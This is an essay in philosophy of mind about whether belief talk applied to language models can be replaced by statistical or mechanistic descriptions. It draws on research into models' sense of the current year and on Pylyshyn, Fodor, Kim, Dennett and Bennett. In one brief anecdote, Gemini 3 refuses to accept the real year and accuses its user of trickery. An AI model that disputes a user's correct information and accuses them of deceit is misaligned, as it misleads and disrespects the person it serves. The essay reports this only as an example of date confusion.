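# Whether intentional generalisations about AI systems' beliefs can be replaced by non-intentional descriptions

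## What intentional generalisations are and what would count as replacing them

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want, as in "she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain". An intentional generalisation is a general statement that predicts or explains a system's behaviour in this way, such as "a system does what it believes will bring about what it wants". ("Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose".) The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such generalisations capture regularities that no physical or purely formal description captures. Engineers and users now apply them to AI systems too. These systems make a good test of Pylyshyn's claim because a researcher who has a model's files can inspect every number in it, and nobody can inspect a brain that completely.

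### One behaviour described twice

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will most likely continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2045 there", "will" is more likely. The switch from past to future tense happens at some year in between. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that, across 13 models, this year differed from the end of the model's training text by only ten months on average. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the switch comes at 2023, the year in which its training text ends.

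We can say that the model believes it is 2023 and puts earlier years in the past tense. We can also describe the same behaviour without mentioning belief, by saying that the model reproduces the proportions of tenses in its training text, where "In [year] there" is usually followed by past-tense verbs for years up to about 2023 and by present and future forms for later years. van Adrichem and colleagues checked this against a sample of the text. When they counted the exact phrase in text from the last stage of the model's main training, the most common tense changed from past to present or future at 2024. In a looser count of years and tenses that appear in the same sentence, it changed at 2023. Both counts gave proportions close to the model's.

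The second description leaves out everything else the model might do about the date. If it believes that it is 2023 and aims to answer truthfully, it should say so when asked, put the age of a person born in 2000 at about 23, and revise both answers if given good evidence that the year is 2030. A real exchange partly followed this pattern. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection, when its training data ran only through 2024. The model refused to accept that the year was 2025, accused him of trickery, and apologised once it could go online. Someone who knew only that the model believed it was 2024 could have guessed much of this, and it is hard to see which phrase counts would have helped them do so.

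Anyone who uses the belief description also commits to predictions that can fail. van Adrichem and colleagues took a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained to expect a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and gave it different years there. When asked for the year, the model stated the prompted one for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the flip in its verbs moved to the prompted year for only 1.7% of the targets. A person who came to believe that it was 1988 would change both their answer and their verbs. One could keep the belief description by saying that the model is merely playing along with the prompt, but then its answer is a poor guide to what it believes. The best of the larger models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the prompted year every time and moved the flip in its verbs to that year for 53% of the targets.

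Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports a cruder failure, in which Google's AI Overview said the current year was 2026 but denied that 2027 was next year. We could not predict both statements by attributing a single belief about the date to the system.

### Contents, and descriptions that leave them out

Content is what a state represents, for example that it is 2023 or that Austin is the capital of Texas. Believing is one attitude to a content and wanting is another. The difference can matter. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) says that an AI system's believing that lenders often turn down some group is very different from its having this as a goal. In an intentional generalisation, p and q can be any contents, and what the system does depends on which ones they are. *The Cognitive Vocabulary*,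 a LibreTexts textbook chapter, quotes Pylyshyn's description of these regularities as ones "that tie goals, beliefs, and actions together in a rational manner".

A non-intentional description mentions no contents. It may be physical (voltages), formal (symbol shapes, or the numbers in a network) or statistical (frequencies in training text). Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, distinguishes the first two from descriptions that do mention contents, using the example of a computer model of the economy that gets a forecast wrong. If the power failed, the explanation is physical. If the program had a bug, the explanation is formal, since it concerns the symbols and the rules for moving them, whatever they stand for. If the program ran as intended and the forecast was still wrong, the explanation has to mention the economy, which is what the symbols are about. Pylyshyn calls this third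 level of description the semantic level.

Formal descriptions are serious rivals because rules based on the shapes of symbols can reproduce each step in a line of reasoning. A machine can derive "John is married to Mary" from "John is married to Mary or John is married to Susan" and "John is not married to Susan" using only rules for "or" and "not", without any information about John or marriage. LibreTexts therefore expresses doubt that the semantic level is really distinct from the symbolic one in cognitive scientists' computer models.

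Multiple realisation is an objection to this. The same higher-level state can occur in physically different systems or arise from physically different causes. Pylyshyn's example is money, since a payment may consist of coins or of codes sent over a network, and the same economic principles hold for both.

Pylyshyn's levels do not include a statistical one, yet a statistical description is the first alternative people propose for language models. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) collects claims that these systems "just" predict the next word, or are only autocomplete, and that talk of their minds is therefore pointless. He replies that almost any intelligent system, including a human brain, can be described at several levels, so a complete account at one level does not rule out the others. He finds explanations from training history a more serious challenge. If a model's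 training on human text already explains why it talks about its feelings, then supposing that it has feelings adds nothing to the explanation.

The phrase counts in the OLMo2 case provide this kind of historical explanation, but they need not compete with an explanation that cites a belief. A sailor who has had no news since 2023 may think that the government of 2023 is still in office, and the last news he read explains how he came to believe it.

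### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OLMo2, for example, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. They then fine-tune the model with a shorter round of training on examples of requests and good responses. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

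After pre-training, OLMo2-1B already showed the flip in verb tense, but ten ways of eliciting the current year produced scattered answers, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, the answers settled on 2023.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. A new system prompt therefore changes the activations but not the weights. Chalmers applies an older distinction between standing beliefs and current judgements to weights and activations. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. In a network, a standing belief like this would be stored in the weights, and a current judgement would appear in the activations.

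Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to tell from the activations whether the chest contained the key. A good score shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers often then alter the activations to see whether the output changes.

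A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one kind of input, and researchers usually label it with a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified this feature, Claude began to talk about the bridge constantly. This is an example of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to its activations while it runs.

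There is some reason to doubt the labels. Other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate feature. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction that seems to represent the year. When they replaced its value for one year with its value for another, the verb changed tense to match. But early in the network's computation, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with values from four-digit numbers that were not dates.

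Identifying which concepts are active in a system is also not enough to identify its beliefs. Chalmers points out that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If a description of a network uses labels like these, it mentions contents, so it is still an intentional description even if the rest of it is numerical.

### Three senses of "replaced"

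A non-intentional description might replace an intentional generalisation in the weak sense that it predicts the behaviour equally well. It might also explain the behaviour equally well, meaning that it covers the same untried cases and shows what they have in common. Or it might show that there are no beliefs. People who say that statistics or circuits "replace" belief talk rarely say which of these they mean.

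A non-intentional description can make correct predictions without replacing an intentional generalisation. Suppose we list which tense OLMo2-1B prefers after "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050. The list mentions no contents and predicts all 101 choices correctly, but it is useless for any other wording. van Adrichem and colleagues tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and twelve sentences in which the verb came before the year. The shift from past to future stayed consistent. "The model believes that it is 2023", unlike the list, covers those sentences. The looser count, of years and tenses anywhere in a sentence, arguably covers them too, which makes it a much better rival than the list. The list also doesn't show that the model has no belief about the date, just as an equally complete list of a person's verbs wouldn't show that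 the person has none.

Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute its next-token probabilities for any input, so there is always a formal description that predicts at least as well as belief talk. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but he objects that people may find it very hard to follow, that it does not tell them why the system acted as it did, and that it may miss generalisations. The first objection is about human limits. The second presupposes that the system has reasons, which is part of the dispute. Only the third bears directly on Pylyshyn's claim. The weights of OLMo2-1B yield no predictions about Gemini, whereas "a model that believes it is 2023 treats 2022 as past" applies to both. A rival description therefore has to cover untried cases in other systems with the same belief, as well as new inputs to the same system.

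Even if a non-intentional description did all this, it would not follow that the system has no beliefs. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules without concluding that gases have no temperature. To conclude that the system has no beliefs, one needs a further premise, for instance that a belief must be a certain kind of inner state and that the system has no such state.

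### Needing belief talk and having beliefs

Even if every alternative to belief talk fails and belief talk is needed, the claim that the system has beliefs with determinate content needs its own support. Content is determinate when there is a fact about which of several rival readings is right.

The fine-tuned OLMo2-1B's answer of "2023" can be read in three ways. The model may believe that the year is 2023, or that the text in front of it dates from 2023, or its state may be only about words, to the effect that "2023" comes next in a text like this. All three readings fit the answer, and all three can be made to fit the verbs. Chalmers asks whether the attitudes of language models are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the question tricky. He adds that theories which fix a state's content by how the system uses it often leave the content indeterminate. If nothing else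 settles the content, an observer might need belief talk even though no fact makes any one reading correct.

Some philosophers are content with that. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, such attributions are irredeemably indeterminate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997). Others, such as Smolin and Wilder in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), set aside what a belief fundamentally is and test how well an inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers.

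How strongly the need to talk about beliefs supports their existence depends on what it takes to have one. Interpretationism, as formulated by Goldstein and Lederman and quoted by Smolin and Wilder, holds that a system has certain beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough. Representational realism holds that a system has a belief only if it has an inner state that carries the belief's content and helps cause its behaviour. Eliminativism holds that there are no beliefs, so a finished science of the system will not mention them.

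## Pylyshyn's lecture audience and the argument that belief laws cannot be dropped

Pylyshyn liked to use his own audience to argue for his claim. In the lecture behind *What is Cognitive Science?*, he asks why there is an audience in the room, and answers that these people had come to believe that someone would give a talk there at that hour. He insists that this is literally true, and that nobody who denies it can explain even such simple behaviour.

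### The audience, the poster and the telephone call

Pylyshyn's evidence is what the audience would have done if its beliefs had been different. People would have stayed away if they had not known the room or the time, had heard that the speaker had not arrived, had been convinced that the announcement was a practical joke, or had thought that a bomb scare had emptied the building. He says one could extend this list without limit, and adds that he would not have come either if he had expected an empty room.

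A listener might learn of the bomb scare from a phone call, a notice on the door or a friend's remark. To predict that she will stay at home, we need to know what the news will lead her to believe and to assume that she draws conclusions. The words "bomb scare" do not refer to the talk, so she has to infer that nobody can get into the building and that the talk is therefore off. For these reasons, Pylyshyn thinks psychology needs words for contents, such as "talk" and "bomb scare", and also a process of inference that produces beliefs which were not in the original message.

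He aims another example at behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to explain behaviour by stimuli and responses, without meanings or goals. To recruit subjects for an experiment, they put up a poster that promises money or course credit to anyone who comes at a certain time, and they assume that people respond to what the poster means. A poster with different wording and a different typeface would bring in the same students, but changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday", a tiny physical change, would bring them in two days later. To predict who turns up, we have to group together all the sentences that would give readers the same belief. The number of such sentences is unlimited, and Pylyshyn holds that they share no physical property.

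Behaviourists rely on meanings during the experiment too. If a subject says "oops" and explains that he meant to press the other button, the experimenter marks the trial as an error or runs it again, rather than recording the remark as another response.

Pylyshyn's most detailed example is in his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), which Campbell (1990) quotes at length in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*. A pedestrian sees a car skid and hit a pole. He hesitates, looks in at the driver, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that he will dial 1 again.

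Pylyshyn then changes the details. If someone had told the pedestrian beforehand that a television crew was rehearsing in the street, he would not have called, although the scene would have been physically the same. He would still have called if he had only heard the driver's cries, or if a passer-by had told him about the crash, although the light and sound reaching him would have been different. With his arm in a cast, he would have asked someone else to dial. All these cases fit the single generalisation that a person who thinks there is an emergency, wants to help and knows the number will call for help. If we described the cases only in terms of light, sound and muscle movements, we would have a separate sequence for each and no reason to group them.

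### The argument in steps

We can set out the reasoning behind these examples as follows.

1. People's behaviour shows regularities, for example that people who think there is an emergency call for help.
2. The causes that belong together in such a regularity form an open-ended class, and all they have in common is their meaning, that is, what they lead the person to believe.
3. No physical or symbolic predicate picks out that class. (A predicate is a description that is true of some things and false of others.)
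4. So if we drop contents, we lose the regularity and keep only a list of separate cases.

The claim that the causes form an open-ended class is empirical, and it seems to be false of some animals. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, compares desert ants with honeybees. A desert ant finds its way home by counting its steps and detecting polarised light. If an experimenter moves the ant, it sets off on the course that would have led home from where it was picked up. We can predict its walk from those few inputs and a calculation on them, without supposing that it believes anything about its nest.

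Honeybees are harder to describe in this way. Menzel and colleagues carried bees in the dark to arbitrary places around their hive, and the bees flew home, some of them by way of a feeder. The view is different from each place, so no short list of stimuli covers all the flights. Knoll argues that we should group the bees' inner states by what they are about, namely the hive. He follows Pylyshyn's Razor, the rule that we should drop contents whenever we can do so without losing explanatory power. By that rule, we can drop contents for the ant but probably not for the bee. The human examples make a stronger case, because the bees' release points at least share the physical property of lying within flying range of the hive. It is hard to think of a comparable property that a poster and a telephone invitation share.

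The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who often worked with Pylyshyn, gave a general reason for thinking that physical predicates cannot replace belief terms in these laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* presents his example of a crumpled shirt. Laws of nature govern such shirts because of their weight and chemistry, but no law of nature applies to anything because it is a crumpled shirt. Yet people notice crumpled shirts and remark on them. Fodor concludes that the law explaining the remark must connect it with the person's representing the thing as a crumpled shirt.

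Campbell replies that we could surely build a crumpled-shirt detector that works most of the time, and that people do no better. This was speculation in 1990, but image classifiers can now recognise thousands of everyday categories. A trained classifier is in effect a very long formal predicate that is true of nearly all pictures of one kind of thing and of few others. So the claim that there is "no physical or symbolic predicate" is too strong for categories that people can recognise by looking. Pylyshyn could answer that engineers find the predicate only by collecting pictures that people have already sorted by what they show. That is a good answer about how we find the predicate, but once we have it, we can apply it to new pictures without asking anyone what they show.

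### Three levels and nine questions about a calculator

Pylyshyn separates the physical, symbolic and semantic levels because he thinks each has its own generalisations. For example, alcohol slows people's reactions for biological reasons, whatever they believe about it. He asks nine questions about an electromechanical calculator to show how the levels explain different things about a simple machine. The table groups the questions by the kind of answer they need.

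| Questions about the calculator | Level of the answer |
|---|---|
| Why is the printing faint, with parts of the numbers missing? | Physical: its electrical and mechanical parts |
| Why do large numbers take longer than small ones? Why does a sine take longer than a sum? Why does the size of a number affect the time for its logarithm but not for addition? Why is the logarithm of 1 especially quick? | Symbolic: the method it follows, and whether it has some answers stored in advance |
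| Why does it leave off digits when an answer is too long for the window? Why is the last digit sometimes off by one? | Between physical and symbolic: the size of its number stores, whatever they consist of |
| Why does the √ key produce what looks like the square root? How does it "know" a logarithm? | Symbolic for the steps; semantic for the claim that the result is the root or the logarithm |

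A calculator's program determines which steps it takes after someone presses the √ key. The claim that these steps yield the square root is about the numbers that the symbols stand for, so a programmer has to refer to those numbers to prove the program correct. In this example, the semantic level explains why the calculator gets the right answer, but we could predict every digit in the display from the program alone.

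Pylyshyn also proposes a way to find out whether a regularity depends on what a system represents. In his example, a sealed box emits electrical spikes. A double spike usually comes before a single one, except after a certain pattern of long and short blips, when the order reverses. We could easily write a program that reproduces this, but we would learn almost nothing about the box from it. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, in which a single spike is *e*, a double spike is *i* and the special pattern is *c*. The regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French or German instead, the regularity would disappear even though the wiring was the same.

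Pylyshyn calls a regularity in people "cognitively penetrable" if it changes in a sensible way when their beliefs or goals change. His 1980 article *Computation and cognition*, which has the same title as his later book, uses this test to separate the mind's fixed capacities from what a person happens to know or want. He also applied it to a famous result about mental images. Stephen Kosslyn had asked people to memorise a map, picture it, concentrate on one place and press a button once they could "see" another. People took longer when the places were further apart, and most researchers concluded that mental images have a spatial layout. When Pylyshyn and his colleagues had people imagine instead that a light went off at one place and came on at another, the relation between distance and time disappeared. In his view, the people in Kosslyn's experiment took longer because they knew that looking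 across a larger distance takes longer, and they imagined doing so.

The test is also useful against purely statistical descriptions. A table of spike frequencies predicts the box's pattern as long as the box keeps sending English. We could predict its pattern in French by counting letters in French books, but only if we already knew that the spikes stand for letters.

### Fodor on the special sciences

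Pylyshyn's argument belongs to a family of arguments about the special sciences, which are all the sciences other than basic physics, including geology, economics and psychology. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, accepted that every event in these sciences is also a physical event, but argued against the view that all their laws reduce to laws of physics.

Suppose economics has a law of the form "whenever S₁, then S₂". To reduce it to physics, we need physical predicates P₁ and P₂ that are true of the same things as S₁ and S₂ respectively, and a physical law of the form "whenever P₁, then P₂". Now let S₁ be a monetary exchange. Payments take many physical forms, such as the coins and network codes in Pylyshyn's example, so the only physical predicate true of them all is an enormous list of alternatives, "A or B or C...". The predicate for S₂ will be another such list. Fodor thought that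 a statement connecting two lists like these is not a law, even if it is true.

He defended this with an example that Campbell repeats. It may be a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. But nobody would call it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

Gresham's law shows what a purely physical description leaves out. Suppose a mint exchanges one gold coin for ten silver ones, while gold is worth eleven times as much as silver on the market. Gold coins will then disappear from circulation, because their owners can get more for the gold elsewhere. A physicist with unlimited time could describe every such case particle by particle. Her descriptions would include the disappearance of heavy coins from the American colonies and of undervalued gold from James I's England, but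 they would not show that these were instances of the same thing.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, asks whether physics can explain each single event that a special science explains and, separately, whether it can explain each of that science's laws. He disagrees with the many philosophers who think that multiple realisation rules out both. A physical account is more detailed and a higher-level account more general, and which we prefer depends on what we want to know. If Sober is right, Pylyshyn's argument shows that we lose something by dropping contents, but not that the physical account fails to explain.

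Fodor's argument also supports only part of what Pylyshyn needs, because it shows at most that the predicates of physics are the wrong ones. A description in terms of symbols and rules does not use those predicates either, since two machines made of different materials can run the same program. If such a description captured all the regularities of thought, contents would be unnecessary even if Fodor were right about physics.

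### Is belief a kind, or is it like jade?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim accepted, for the sake of argument, that mental states have many physical realisations, but drew the opposite conclusion. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look similar but differ chemically. Suppose we examine many pieces of jade, all of them green, and then learn that they were all jadeite. We then have no reason to expect nephrite to be green, so our evidence never supported "all jade is green". For a generalisation to be a law, evidence from some members of a class has to carry over to the others, and evidence about jadeite does not carry over to nephrite.

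Kim thinks that psychological kinds are in the same position if their realisations are physically diverse. On any occasion, a mental state can cause only what its physical realisation causes, so we should expect different realisations to behave differently. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock quotes and rejects Kim's conclusion that such kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". On Kim's view, there could still be a science of human psychology, and perhaps one for another species, but no general science of belief.

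In his 1997 reply, Fodor pointed out that special-science generalisations hold across very different physical systems. He asked why, in that case, there is anything except physics, and admitted that he had no answer. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes up the question.

Coins and network codes differ physically far more than jadeite and nephrite do, yet what economists learn about payments in coin often carries over to payments by code. This suggests that physical variety alone does not make a kind like jade, and that we have to find out case by case whether evidence carries over.

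Kim's objection hardly affects Pylyshyn's own examples, in which various causes, such as posters, phone calls and cries for help, act on people whose brains are much alike. Kim could allow a law about human beings who think there is an emergency. The objection matters much more for a law that covers both people and language models. If a finding about how people's beliefs change in the face of counter-evidence failed to hold for language models, "belief" in this wide sense would be like jade. If findings about each group kept holding for the other, Kim's comparison would look wrong. Agreement among language models alone would be weaker evidence against it, because most of them have much the same design and learn from much the same text.

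### Laws that hold only "other things being equal"

Nobody thinks that belief laws are true without exception. A woman may believe that there is a talk at four and want to hear it, but faint on the way there. The usual remedy is to say that the laws hold "other things being equal". This risks reducing them to "people do what they believe will get them what they want, except when they don't", which nobody could refute.

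Fodor thought his view would lead us to expect the exceptions. If a law of economics or psychology depends on many different physical mechanisms, some of these will occasionally break down, and a lower-level science can then explain what went wrong. Campbell finds this too easy, and asks how we could test whether a generalisation is a law if we may set aside every failure. But he also points out that physicists make similar allowances. The formula for a pendulum's period is false of an iron pendulum near a strong magnet, and no one rejects it for that reason.

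Physicists can blame a magnet when a pendulum doesn't swing as predicted, because they can detect the magnet independently with a compass. By the same standard, fainting is a good excuse when a belief law's prediction fails, since a doctor can confirm it. We should be more suspicious of a hidden wish or doubt when the only evidence for it is that the prediction failed.

Many apparent exceptions to the belief law are also consistent with it. When people stay at home because of a bomb scare, they break the crude rule "people who have read the announcement come to the talk", but they do what the belief law predicts for people who think the building is closed. However, the law predicts nothing until we know a good deal about what else the person believes. Pylyshyn remarks that the list of things that would have kept his audience away has no end. This helps his case by showing how much the belief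 law covers, but it is also awkward for him, because it means that nobody could write down in advance all the conditions under which a given announcement will fill a room.

In practice we predict one another's behaviour surprisingly well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Fodor's story of a stranger who telephones from Arizona and asks him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight, and days later both men are at the airport. He adds that if he had failed to appear, the airline would more likely have been at fault. Excuses of that sort ought to worry us, but we can check this one by looking at the arrivals board.

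### Describing the behaviour as action from the start

Pylyshyn says that the pedestrian's next act belongs to the category "phone for help". But phoning for help already means acting with a certain aim. If we sort behaviour by people's aims, we will naturally have to mention aims to explain it. Campbell adds that if trying to get help just is acting with the intention of getting help, citing the intention explains nothing.

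Campbell makes a similar complaint about causes. In 1980 Pylyshyn described a woman, Mary, who runs out of a burning building after smelling smoke, hearing the alarm or receiving a phone call. According to Pylyshyn, these causes are alike in that Mary interprets each as meaning that there is a fire. Campbell replies that this only groups the causes by their effect on Mary, so the grouping can hardly explain that effect.

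We can avoid the complaint about aims by describing the behaviour in neutral terms. Mary's body is outside the building at ten past three, Fodor's body is at an airport in Arizona on Tuesday afternoon, and the pedestrian's finger is on the key marked 1. These descriptions mention no aims, and we still predict the events by working out what the people believe. Each single prediction is a real one, but we lose the connection between cases. The man with his arm in a cast presses no key, and nothing in the neutral description connects him with the man who does.

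The complaint about causes is harder to answer. "Whatever makes Mary think that there is a fire" does not explain why she thinks so. A better explanation has to let us say in advance which new messages will have this effect, and we can do that if we know what Mary already believes and what the messages mean. If she reads French, we can predict that a note saying *le bâtiment est en feu* will send her outside, even if she has never seen such a note. Classifying the note by meaning is not circular here, because we get the meaning of the French sentence from a dictionary and not from Mary's reaction to it.

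### Do the symbols do all the work?

Pylyshyn and Fodor both believed that the mind is a kind of computer, in which the shapes of inner symbols determine what happens next. Someone who agrees with them about almost everything else could therefore object that every regularity at the semantic level follows from rules at the symbolic level. The earlier inference about John's marriage needed only rules for "or" and "not". LibreTexts cites what John Haugeland called the formalist's motto, which extends the point to formal systems in general: if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself.

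Fodor thought the great strength of the computer model was that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it shows how a mere mechanism can get from true thoughts to further true thoughts. But once we know how the mechanism works, we may wonder why we should still talk about what the thoughts mean. Stephen Stich built a theory of mind on the suggestion that psychologists can do without such talk.

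Pylyshyn used Mary to answer this. We might say that a certain formula appears in her head whenever she smells smoke, hears the alarm or gets the call, and that the formula makes her run. Pylyshyn thinks this does not explain why the same formula appears in such different circumstances, or why it makes her leave the building rather than sit down. He thinks both make sense if the formula means that the building is on fire. Campbell is not persuaded, because saying what the formula means does not tell us how it got there. He agrees that how Mary comes to have it is a good question, but says we answer it by studying her senses and her other inner states.

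A better reply appeals to multiple realisation again, this time of symbols. Knoll, following Fodor, points out that one belief may correspond to different symbols in different people, or in one person at different times. He imagines a town in which twice as many people as usual go to the grocery store one Saturday. Some had seen an advertisement, some heard from friends, and others noticed the traffic and guessed there was a sale. They all believed there was a sale, but they reached that belief by different inner steps. If we identify a symbol by its place in the whole network of a person's inner states, no two shoppers need have had the same symbol for that belief.

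Campbell also argues against this. Suppose that Mary and her neighbour have different symbols for "the building is on fire". If the difference affects what they do, it is odd to say that they are in the same psychological state. If it has no effect, we should count the two symbols as one. But there are cases in between. Two calculators may store numbers in different codes, and so differ in the last digit of some answers, yet both still add. We can't work out one calculator's program from the other's, but knowing that they add lets us predict nearly everything either will print. So Campbell's objection seems right about any single system whose rules we know, but much less convincing about what several systems have in common.

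### Carrying the argument over to a language model

Some of these difficulties do not arise with a language model. Its outputs are tokens, so we can describe its behaviour without mentioning aims. Anyone with its weights has the full formal description and does not have to guess at hidden symbols. Pylyshyn might have resisted the comparison, since LibreTexts reports that he and Fodor denied in 1988 that networks of connected nodes have the kind of structure that thought requires. But the four steps of his argument do not depend on that view.

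They would hold only if the model responded alike to some class of prompts that share a meaning but no formal feature. Suppose we ask a model what the people in an office should do next. One prompt contains the sentence "the building is on fire", and another contains the same sentence in Finnish. A third contains only a log of smoke detector alarms and rising temperatures. A fourth contains the English sentence as a line from a play the staff are rehearsing. If the model's advice depends on meaning, it should tell people to leave in the first three cases and to carry on in the last.

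Prompts with the same meaning and no words in common are easy to find, but showing that they have nothing formal in common is much harder. Sentences with similar meanings tend to appear in similar surroundings in the training text, so a statistical predicate may cover the class. The prompts may also produce activations with a shared pattern, which a researcher could write down as a list of numbers. Defining the pattern as whatever the fire prompts have in common would not be enough, because that would group them by meaning again. The researcher would need a pattern that picks out new fire prompts before anyone has read them and leaves out the play. To match what the belief description covers, she would also need a way of finding the pattern in other models, whose numbers are different. We can't learn from Pylyshyn's examples whether such a pattern exists, so we have to examine particular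 systems.

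## A thermostat, a chess program and the test for when belief talk adds something

A thermostat is probably the simplest device to which philosophers have seriously applied the words "believes" and "wants". We can say that it wants the room to be at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit, believes that the room is colder, and turns the heating on because it believes this will warm the room. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett grants that this description fits what the thermostat does, but thinks we should reject it because a mechanical description covers all the same cases. The switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70, and we can explain why without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal.

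Suppose someone holds a candle near the thermostat on a cold day. On both descriptions, the heating goes off. But to get this result from the belief description, we have to add that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm, and our only reason for adding this is the temperature of the switch.

### The unity condition

Bennett draws a general rule, the unity condition, from such cases. Under this rule, a system really has beliefs and goals only if a single intentional account covers some class of its inputs and outputs and no single mechanistic generalisation does. The intentional account must be that the system had one goal and, on each occasion, did what it thought would achieve it. A generalisation is mechanistic if all the inputs are of one sensory kind and all the outputs are movements of one kind, apart from a few adjustable settings.

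A chameleon that catches flies may fail this test. If one fairly simple mechanism links the fly's position to the direction of the tongue, we will probably stop talking about what the chameleon thinks. Another animal might hunt rabbits by sight, sound and smell, and run, dig or keep still as the situation requires. Its inputs have nothing in common except that each is evidence that some action would get it a rabbit. Grouping them this way lets us predict that it will go after the next rabbit, even if we can't say how. Pylyshyn made much the same point about posters and phone calls, but Bennett turns it into a test of whether a particular system has beliefs. The answer is a matter of degree, since a pattern of behaviour may depend on one mechanism, a handful or thousands.

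Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when a biologist discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. How the animal perceives the inputs also matters. Several situations may seem to us to have only another animal's fear in common. But if the animal we are studying detects the same smell in all of them, a mechanistic generalisation covers them after all.

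Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still catch them intentionally. Bennett agrees if the creature makes its one movement in response to many different clues, because variety in the inputs is enough. This matters for language models, whose outputs are all tokens.

The same method can help us choose between two belief descriptions. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want the other monkeys to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. Bennett would credit it with a thought about beliefs only if this covered cases that the simpler thought did not. Suppose that it also cries when all the others are already in trees. We can still explain this without a thought about beliefs, by saying that the monkey wants the others to be in a tree, whether they have to climb or just stay there. Bennett thinks we are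 unlikely ever to have good grounds for saying that a nonhuman animal tried to make another believe something.

### Three ways to predict a chess move

In his 1971 article "Intentional Systems", Dennett used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he calls the physical, design and intentional stances. Suppose we are playing White against a program, have carelessly put a rook where a black bishop can take it for nothing, and want to predict Black's reply.

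From the physical stance, we would treat the computer like any other physical object. Coyne (2023), in *Intentional systems*, quotes Dennett's remark that such predictions rest on "the actual physical state of the particular object" and on the laws of nature. We would need to know the voltage at every transistor when we enter our move, then calculate billions of voltage changes until the display changed. The result would be a list of bright and dark pixels, and we would need to know chess notation to recognise it as a bishop taking a rook. But we could also predict what happens if the processor overheats halfway through its computation.

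From the design stance, we ignore the electronics and assume that the machine works as its makers intended. We need the program, the position on the board and any settings that affect the choice, such as how many moves ahead the program searches. A typical program lists the legal moves, follows the possible replies, scores each resulting position and chooses the move that leads to the best score. If we worked through these steps with pencil and paper and made no mistakes, we would predict the program's move every time, even when a bug in the scoring made it choose a terrible one.

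To predict the program's move from the intentional stance, we need only the position and the rules of chess. We assume that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, look for Black's best move, and see that the bishop should take the rook. This takes a second, and it works against a program we have never seen. But Dennett (1991) notes in *Real Patterns* that the stance can usually eliminate only 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three out of thirty. Against a program much stronger than we are, we may not be able to predict any of its moves in a complicated position, but we can be confident that it will win.

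When the stances give different predictions, Dennett says, we should trust the physical stance over the design stance, and the design stance over the intentional stance. If the code shows that a bug will make the program ignore our rook, we should expect it to ignore the rook. But the physical and design stances take far more calculation, and what we learn from them about one machine is harder to apply to another.

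It is not obvious whether a chess program meets the unity condition. "It plays the move with the best score" is one rule that covers every move, much as the rule about 66 and 70 degrees covers the thermostat. However, the score depends on many details of the position. The positions in which Black can win a rook for nothing share no simple arrangement of pieces, so they are hardly of one sensory kind. By Bennett's definition, the program seems to meet the condition to some extent, although it has only one goal.

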